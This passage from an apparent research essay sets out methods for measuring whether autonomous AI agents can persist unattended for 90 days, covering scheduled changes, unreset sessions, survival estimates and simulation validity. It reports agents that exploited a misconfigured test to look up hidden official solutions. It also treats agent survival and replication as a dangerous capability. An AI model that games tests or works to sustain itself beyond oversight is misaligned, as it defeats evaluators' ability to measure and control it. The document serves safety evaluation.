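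In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. For each task they wrote a set of possible repairs, some right and some wrong, and ran every one. A check that used only typical inputs passed 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, written from the release note to exercise the change, cut this to 6.5%. Both figures are shares of the wrong repairs that the researchers wrote, not the rates at which models make mistakes.

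For those, the researchers had four models choose repairs from the menus, with 456 attempts each under each condition.

| Model | Correct repairs accepted, typical inputs | Wrong repairs accepted, typical inputs | Wrong repairs accepted, with the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | 398 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 354 | 49 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 320 | 71 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 268 | 98 | 24 |

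GPT-5.6 luna, the strongest of these models, made the fewest silent mistakes, but its mistakes may be harder to catch. When the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu, it produced only 23 wrong programs that ran cleanly. On average, 71% of these passed on the typical inputs, and 48% still passed with the extra input. For gpt-oss-20b, the extra input reduced the share that passed from 52% to 11%.

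The model's own tests didn't solve the problem. Fifteen of luna's wrong programs passed both the typical inputs and the tests luna had written, and only four of them failed on the extra input. The numbers are small, and luna is a cheap model, so it's unclear whether the pattern holds for the best models.

Silent failures matter most when nobody is monitoring the agent. In a company, a customer or an accountant may eventually complain about a wrong total, but an agent running alone gets no complaint, or gets one only after the damage has spread.

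Suppose a new version of a certificate tool saves its files in a different folder. The agent updates its renewal script, the script runs without an error, and the website stays up. But the web server still uses the old certificate from the old folder. Three weeks later, that certificate expires and visitors see a warning. A test that ended right after the repair would have counted the repair as a success.

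An evaluator should therefore keep the run going until the repaired part is needed, which in this example means moving the date past the old certificate's expiry. The evaluator should also monitor what visitors receive but hide the results from the agent, so that the agent has to notice any failure itself.

### Let mistakes carry over

Most agent benchmarks give the agent a clean start for each task. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) removed the reset from two existing benchmarks. One consists of chores for a personal assistant with email, calendar and contacts, and the other consists of programming problems from real code projects. An agent worked through up to 20 chores or 40 programming problems in a single session, and the researchers compared each result with the result of the same task done from a clean start.

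The session kept the agent's conversation and files. The assistant's mailbox and calendar also stayed as the agent had left them, including its mistakes. The programming benchmark was less demanding because the researchers restored the code to the correct starting version before every task.

The average scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their usual results, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by 5.9 percentage points. But the agents became less consistent. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, yet the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell from 44.5% to 36.9%. That share matters more for persistence than the average does, because an agent that solves a problem in two runs out of three may not survive the run in which it fails.

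The agents also took shortcuts in the small programs they wrote and reused in later tasks. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, which worked until a task needed the 131st. Across the three models, runs with such a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that checked whether they had fetched everything. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the example shows how an early shortcut can cause failures in later tasks.

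When Froger and colleagues enlarged the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens, so that the agents could keep nearly all their history, all three models did worse on the programming tasks. DeepSeek scored 15.1 points lower than it had from a clean start.

Training did help a smaller Meta model, Muse Glimmer-30B, which at first scored 45.8% on the programming tasks from a clean start and 25.6% in a continuing session. After training on series of assistant tasks without resets, it scored 42.0% in a continuing session, although the training included no programming. Developers could therefore close much of the gap fairly quickly, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that next year's models will have a weakness found in this year's.

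Keeping an agent's session going between tasks can also expose faults in the test. In an early trial with a badly configured machine, agents found that they could look up the official solutions in the project's hidden history. They remembered this, and by the third task they were solving everything. The agents had never exploited the flaw when they were reset after every task.

*No Reset* still replayed any attempt disrupted by a machine crash, a dropped connection or an outage at the model's provider, so that the failure wouldn't affect later tasks. Like METR's restarts, these replays remove failures that a persistent agent would have to survive.

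A persistence test should instead schedule failures. The evaluator can reboot the machine without warning, cut off the model for three hours and fill the disk, then check whether the agent recovers and still has a record of what it was doing. Only a failure of the evaluator's own equipment, such as the logging system, should justify a replay.

| Benchmark | When the environment changes | What the agent keeps | What the researchers restore |
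|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Between versions of the shop | Nothing, except in the memory experiment | New data and tasks for every version |
| Xu and colleagues, terminal tasks | Between episodes | Nothing, unless the harness adds a memory | A prepared workspace for every version |
| Xu and colleagues, software tasks | Between updates | Nothing, unless the harness adds a memory | Correct code after every update |
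| Huang and colleagues | During a series of tasks, unannounced | Notes, skills, records and the system's state | A new conversation for every task |
| Froger and colleagues | No scheduled changes to tools or rules | Conversation and files; for the assistant, also its mailbox and calendar | Code before every programming task; attempts hit by crashes |

### The same change can affect two agents differently

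A newly started agent has no old scripts for a software change to break. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* that a test should apply the same change to agents with different histories. They imagine a statistics service that renames one of its settings. An agent with no stored routines may get an error and stop, while one with a saved reporting routine may patch the call but keep calculating from the old setting, and so put wrong figures in later reports.

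This argument relies on invented examples rather than an experiment, but it fits the results from the continuing sessions. It also means that the timing of the changes matters, because on the first day the agent won't yet have built up the scripts and notes that make a change dangerous. A better test lets the agent work for a while before anything changes, or starts some copies from the saved state of an agent that has already run for weeks. Comparing those copies with fresh ones would show how much of the risk comes from the agent's own history.

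### From repairs to survival

Suppose a scheduled-change test gives a reliable repair rate, r, the chance that the agent fixes a change that would otherwise stop it. If 12 such changes arrive in 90 days, the agent notices them all, each repair succeeds or fails independently, and one failure ends the run, the chance of lasting 90 days is

P(survives 90 days) = r¹²

An agent with a repair rate of 80% has only a 7% chance of survival. At 95% the chance is 54%, and at 99% it is 89%. To reach a 90% chance, the agent needs a repair rate of 99.1%.

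The simple formula can greatly overestimate or underestimate survival. The table shows survival if the agent also misses 5% of the changes, and the lowest and highest survival possible when repairs aren't independent.

| Repair rate | Survival, independent repairs | Same, but 5% of changes go unnoticed | Range if repairs aren't independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 4% | 0 to 80% |
| 95% | 54% | 29% | 40 to 95% |
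| 99% | 89% | 48% | 88 to 99% |

Missed changes hurt the agents that are best at repairs most. For an agent with a 99% repair rate, missing one change in 20 cuts survival from 89% to 48%, so it would gain far more from noticing more changes than from improving its repairs.

The last column gives the range of survival rates across every possible pattern of failure. At a repair rate of 95%, 5% of runs would fail at each of the 12 changes. If these are different runs each time, 60% of runs are lost and 40% survive. If they are the same runs each time, 95% survive. The true survival rate is probably between the figure for independent failures and the top of the range, because failures tend to cluster. In EvoArena, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 53.8% of the terminal versions. If its results had been independent, it would have completed a chain of five less than 5% of the time, but it completed 39.3% of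 the chains, presumably because some chores were easy for it in every version.

Accumulated mistakes lower the agent's chance of survival. If its repair rate starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point after each change, because it is working with increasingly messy scripts and notes, that chance is 26% instead of 54%.

A weak check can also make the repair rate look too high. On typical inputs, GPT-5.6 luna appeared to succeed in 420 of its 456 attempts (92%), but only 398 of those repairs (87% of attempts) were correct. Those tasks aren't a sample of what an agent would meet in 90 days, but if they were, the apparent rate would imply 37% survival and the true rate 20%.

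But the agent can sometimes survive a failed repair by dropping a feature or trying again the next day. If only a quarter of failed repairs end the run, a 95% repair rate gives 86% survival.

Packing the changes together shortens the test but doesn't reduce the number of repairs needed. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent completes at least 99.1% of repairs takes about 340 repairs in a row without a failure. The 29 failure-free 90-day runs needed to show 90% survival directly would include 348 repairs. If a packed run takes one day, an evaluator can finish all 29 in a month on one machine, or in a day on 29 machines. Packed runs can replace slow ones only if they fail for the same reasons.

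### Where should the changes come from?

The calculation assumes 12 breaking changes, and the result depends heavily on that number. With a repair rate of 95%, survival over 90 days is 81% if there are 4 breaking changes and 21% if there are 30. Even if an evaluator measures the repair rate carefully, the survival estimate is unreliable if the number of changes is a guess.

The number of breaking changes depends on what the agent uses. An agent with its own model, one server and a simple website may face very few, while one that calls a dozen online services could face many. The evaluator should first list everything the agent depends on, then read the release notes, shutdown notices and incident reports for those items from the past year or two. Many of the changes they find will be harmless to the agent.

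A more direct method is to save a complete copy of the agent's set-up, start it again 90 days later and count what no longer works. This misses problems that came and went in between, such as a faulty release withdrawn after two days. Real-time runs would catch those, so even one or two can help to set the rate of problems for many faster runs.

Evaluators should then draw changes at random from the list, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Existing benchmarks instead use changes chosen to test particular abilities, so their scores are useful for comparing models but can't be used directly as r in r¹². Bug reports offer some guidance on the proportions. Qian and colleagues cite a study of 998 reports from software for building agents, in which 33% concerned incorrect use of an interface and 22% concerned incompatible interfaces. But we can't tell from these percentages how often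 any one agent will meet such problems.

The evaluator should give the agent notice of any change that would come with notice in real life. For example, before a model is shut down, the provider's warning should arrive in an inbox that the agent has to remember to check. If every change comes without warning, the test will be too hard for agents that read their mail, and evaluators won't be able to tell which agents do.

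Recent changes are better for this test than old ones, because a model may have learned about an old change in training. In *Accepted but Wrong*, GPT-5.6 luna chose a correct first repair in 37 of 45 Python tasks with the release notes, and in the same number without them. The model may have remembered the changes, but Chen and colleagues point out that it could often have worked out the repair from the old program and the requirements. They also included a version of SQLite released on 9 October 2026, probably after the models' training ended. An agent running for the next 90 days will meet only changes released after its training.

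### What no list can contain

A list of changes will miss those that nobody recorded. A provider may alter how a service behaves without mentioning it, and such changes are the most likely to cause silent failures. The list will also miss changes that depend on what the agent does. For example, a hosting company might ask for identity documents if the agent's traffic looks odd, and that request would not appear in any release note. Li and colleagues say they still have to add changes in policy, permissions, tool behaviour and user behaviour to their system.

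An evaluator can at least estimate how much is missing. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next change will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that appear only once in the records divided by the total number of recorded changes. If a year's records contain 40 breaking changes and six kinds appear only once, the chance is about 15%. The chance of meeting at least one new kind over the next 12 changes is then about 86%.

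Even an agent that can repair everything on the list will probably face something that isn't on it within 90 days. The evaluator can ask another team to invent new kinds of changes and measure the repair rate on those separately. If the agent makes 99% of the familiar repairs but only 70% of the unfamiliar ones, its average repair rate is about 94.7%, and its chance of lasting 90 days drops from 89% to 52%.

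## Combine the results into a judgement about persistence

"This agent can survive for months" is too vague to test. A testable claim states which agent, which duty, how many days, what help is allowed, which changes the agent will face and what share of runs must survive. For example:

> In at least half of all runs, Agent A (this model version and harness, one rented server, $5,000) will keep this website online for 90 days from 1 March 2027, with no outage longer than 72 hours and no rescues, despite any changes its suppliers make.

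Engineers define reliability in much the same way, as the probability of performing as required for a time interval under given conditions. Those conditions include any maintenance, according to Electropedia's *reliability* entry. FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, a US aviation rule, prescribes wording for the flight manuals of twin-engine airliners that fly far from any airport. The manual must identify the longest diversion the finding covers and the maintenance standard it assumes, then add: "This finding does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS." A report on an AI agent could likewise state what its result doesn't cover.

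It can be hard to define which agent a judgement about persistence covers. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a trading agent that ran on live market data, with pretend money, from 8 April to 10 September 2026. Its code and prompts stayed the same only from 16 July, so a claim about one fixed system can cover only the last 57 of the 156 days. The agent also switched automatically between models from two companies, so the claim would have to name both.

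### What each test design can show

Zhu and Cai sort evidence about agents by what it is most useful for and what it typically misses, and we can sort test designs the same way. In this table, a false alarm is a result that makes an agent look able to persist when it isn't, and false comfort is a result that makes an agent look unable to persist when it is able.

| Design | Can show | Cannot show | Time needed | Typical false alarm | Typical false comfort |
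|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short replication test | The agent can set up a working copy | Whether the copy runs next week | Minutes to hours | Reading a high copying rate as long life | Reading a refusal or a poor harness as inability |
| Real-time run | Survival through one period's real changes | How another period or another copy would go | The full 90 days | Somebody rescued the agent and didn't record it | The agent was bad at choosing stock, not at upkeep |
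| Simulated clock | Whether the agent acts on the right day, and how much runs vary | Whether its program survives the wait | Hours | The clock stops during an outage | The agent suspects a test and holds back |
| Scheduled changes | Repairs to known kinds of change | How it handles changes nobody listed | A day to two weeks | A wrong repair passes a weak check | Changes arrive so fast that faults overlap |
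| Unreset sequences | Damage from the agent's own notes and shortcuts | The effect of outside changes | Hours to days | The evaluator restores correct code between tasks | A poor note-keeping system |

Evaluators usually report such results separately. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists consistency (succeeding on every repeat) and robustness (coping with injected errors or a web page that changes mid-task) as separate parts of reliability. An agent needs both at once to last 90 days, so a judgement about persistence has to combine the two results.

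### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent has to look after a website for 90 days. In a scheduled-change test, it makes 190 of 200 repairs correctly, or 95%. If 12 breaking changes arrive during the 90 days and one failed repair ends the run, the agent has a 54% chance of repairing all 12 correctly.

The evaluator also gives the agent 2,000 tasks in unreset sequences, and it ruins its own set-up four times. The website needs two such tasks a day, so this is equivalent to 1,000 days of work, and the internal failure rate is 0.004 per day. At a constant rate, the chance of getting through 90 days is e^(−0.36), or 70%. If the two causes of failure are independent,

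P(survives 90 days) = 0.54 × 0.70 = 0.38

Five agents then run in real time, and two of them (40%) reach day 90 without a rescue, which seems to agree closely with the prediction.

Five runs barely test the prediction that 38% of agents survive. Two of the five would survive 34% of the time if the true rate were 38%, 20% of the time if it were 20%, and 23% of the time if it were 60%. The 95% confidence interval from these runs alone is 5% to 85%. Even if none had survived, the prediction would still be plausible, since a true rate of 38% would produce that result 9% of the time. Measuring the survival rate to within ten percentage points would take about 90 runs.

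The evaluator can learn more from the causes of failure than from the number of survivors. The prediction implies that upstream changes cause roughly two-thirds of the failures and internal decay causes the rest. If all three failed agents had run out of money, the match between 38% and 40% would be a coincidence.

The prediction is also uncertain. With 190 successes in 200 repairs, the chance of surviving the upstream changes could be from 32% to 75%. With four internal failures in 1,000 days, the chance of surviving internal failures could be from 40% to 91%. Combining the two ranges gives an overall chance of survival of about 18% to 57%.

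That range assumes the two causes are independent. In 100 runs, upstream changes would end 46 and internal failures 30. The number that survive could be anywhere from 24, if no run has both problems, to 54, if all 30 internal failures occur in runs that upstream changes would also end. The failures probably overlap partly, because an agent with messy notes is likely to make worse repairs too. But if the evaluator tested repairs only on fresh agents, the 54% survival rate for upstream changes is too high.

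The conversion from tasks to days matters even more. If the website needed ten tasks a day instead of two, the same four failures would give a rate of 0.02 per day, and the combined estimate would fall from 38% to 9%.

The calculation leaves out removal by defenders, loss of funds and changes nobody listed. Each can only reduce the number of survivors. If 90% of agents survived each one (another invented figure), overall survival would drop from 38% to 27%. The real-time runs include unlisted changes, and loss of funds if nobody tops up the account, but they don't test removal. Five runs are also too few to distinguish 27% from 38%. The estimate is for a single agent, and a population of copies could last longer unless a single cause stopped them all at once.

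### Run the same 30 days twice

Petersson of Andon Labs says that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation", according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. An evaluator who wants to rely on a simulated clock should therefore measure this difference.

To compare a live run with a simulated one, researchers can start several agents on a real duty for 30 days and record every message, price and outage the agents could have encountered. Fresh copies with the same starting files then go through the recording on a simulated clock, with the same model, harness, duty and scoring. Some keys should expire within the 30 days so that the comparison covers renewals.

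*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) follows this pattern in a chemistry laboratory. The same agent, tools and checks worked with a real instrument and with a simulator that returned stored measurements, and only the connection to the instrument changed.

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison from smart homes. It measured false clearance risk, the chance that something fails in reality after passing in simulation. All 240 trials of switching a light on or off passed in the simulator. In the real home, a camera found 42 failures when it checked within a fraction of a second, but none once the light had settled. The simulator was therefore reliable about the final state but missed failures in the first moments. A test with a simulated clock can similarly miss failures that would occur during the waiting it skips.

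A second simulator didn't help because it agreed with the first in every case both could assess, so it missed whatever the first one missed. Zhan and colleagues also found no false clearances in the checks they could complete at two other sites, which is a reason to repeat the validation when the duty or the set-up changes.

For a dangerous ability, evaluators also need to measure the opposite error: how often does an agent survive in reality after failing in simulation?

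Two runs of the same agent can end differently by chance, as they often did in the replays by Jin and colleagues. The evaluator should therefore repeat the simulated runs and check how often their results differ before attributing a mismatch to the clock. The trading agent's developers similarly re-run unchanged prompts on the same inputs to measure how much the model's output varies on its own.

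Paired runs can also correct a biased simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a formula that amounts to

estimated real success = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose agents survive 30 days in 70% of 200 simulated runs. In ten paired runs, seven survive in simulation, and five of those seven also survive in reality. The correction is −20 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 50%. Its margin of error is about 26 points either way, compared with 31 for the ten real runs alone, a modest gain for 200 extra runs. Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real robot trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, notes that extra simulated runs added no precision in a setting where simulation predicted reality poorly.

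Simulation can predict reality poorly. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine robot-control models in simulation and in reality and found rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.58, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order. The error can also change direction with task difficulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a study in which simulated customers made agents look worse than real customers did on hard tasks, but better on moderately difficult ones. A correction measured on easy upkeep may therefore be wrong for difficult repairs.

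These comparisons don't cover weeks of unattended upkeep. Reliability engineers have compared accelerated tests with years of use, and their results are a reason for caution about relying on short tests. *How do heterogeneities in operating environments affect field failure predictions* (2014) reports that products' lifetimes often vary more in customers' hands than accelerated tests suggest, largely because conditions of use differ between customers. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2007) says that engineers typically justify extrapolating from accelerated tests with a physical model of how the product fails, or with enough experience of testing similar products. AI evaluators have no such model for agents, so they need to build up experience of testing similar agents.

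### Judge a model before its 90-day run can finish

A developer may have to decide about a new model within weeks. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem when Boeing asked them to approve its 777 for long flights away from airports as soon as it entered service. Approval usually required experience in airline service first. Under its *Special Conditions* (1994), the FAA instead accepted five things: a design meant to prevent engine shutdowns, fixes for problems on earlier aircraft, extensive tests (including 3,000 cycles on an engine and 1,000 flights), a failure record comparable to that of approved aircraft, and a system for tracking and fixing new problems. The FAA wrote that "no single element is sufficient by itself".

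It chose 3,000 cycles because, on earlier aircraft, 99% of the problems that shut down an engine in flight had appeared by then. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents, such as the share of 90-day failures that appear by day 30. Evaluators could start collecting the data for one by always keeping a few real-time runs going on current models.

By the time a new model arrives, its predecessor may have finished 90 days in real time. The evaluator runs both models on a simulated clock and uses the old model's results to estimate the gap between simulation and reality. Suppose the old model survives 50% of simulated runs and 40% of real ones, and the new model survives 80% of simulated runs. If the new model's rate also drops by ten percentage points, its real survival rate is 70%. If the rate drops by a fifth, as the old model's did, it is 64%. Both estimates could be badly wrong if the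 new model is better at recognising simulations.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of a related method on conversations. OpenAI had a newer model write the next reply in real conversations with older models, then used the results to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the test environment differed from the real one. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that the new model would behave like its predecessor. But for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, its forecasts were closer in 8 of 11 cases. An evaluator of persistence should therefore report the predecessor's result alongside the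 forecast, and check both against a real-time run of the new model.

Evaluators can also test a new model on its predecessor's failures. Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, copies the history of a real business up to a chosen moment and continues it in simulation. One of its AI-run radio stations had played a song associated with Nazi marches at a listener's request, so the company replayed that request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. An evaluator could similarly start a new model from the point just before its predecessor lost a password or missed a bill. If the new model succeeded, that would show only that the old failure no longer rules out persistence.

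Putting the new model into a real run already under way doesn't help to judge its persistence, for the same reason as in Project Vend. The Stockholm café appeared to do better after Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5, but Gemini had faced the unusual demand that followed the launch publicity. The evaluator needs to give the new model its own run from day one, and can update the judgement on days 30, 60 and 90.

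The FAA was deciding whether an aircraft was reliable enough, so doubt was a reason to withhold approval. When persistence is the danger and the tests can't rule it out, the developer should choose safeguards on the assumption that the model can persist.

### Wordings that fit the evidence

These examples use the invented results above, plus a few more.

| Result | A report may write | It may not write |
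|---|---|---|
| Replication test passed | "In 29 of 36 attempts, the agent set up a copy that answered a query." | "The agent can sustain itself." |
| Replication test failed | "The agent made no working copy within two hours in this harness." | "The agent cannot replicate." |
| Real-time runs | "Two of five agents lasted 90 days without a rescue. The 95% range is 5% to 85%." | "The agent has a 40% chance of lasting 90 days." |
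| Simulated clock | "In 28 of 30 replays, the agent did every job on the right day." | "The agent ran unattended for three months." |
| Scheduled changes | "The agent correctly repaired 190 of 200 changes drawn from last year's records." | "The agent can adapt to changes on the internet." |
| Unreset sequences | "The agent ruined its set-up four times in 2,000 tasks." | "The agent fails once every 250 days", unless the report also gives the number of tasks per day |
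| Combined estimate | "We estimate 38% survival (18% to 57% if the causes are independent), leaving out removal, loss of funds and unlisted changes." | "The agent has a 38% chance of surviving on the internet." |
| Forecast for a new model | "We expect 64% to 70% if simulation misleads us as much as it did for the previous model. A real-time run ends on 1 June." | "The new model passed our 90-day test." |
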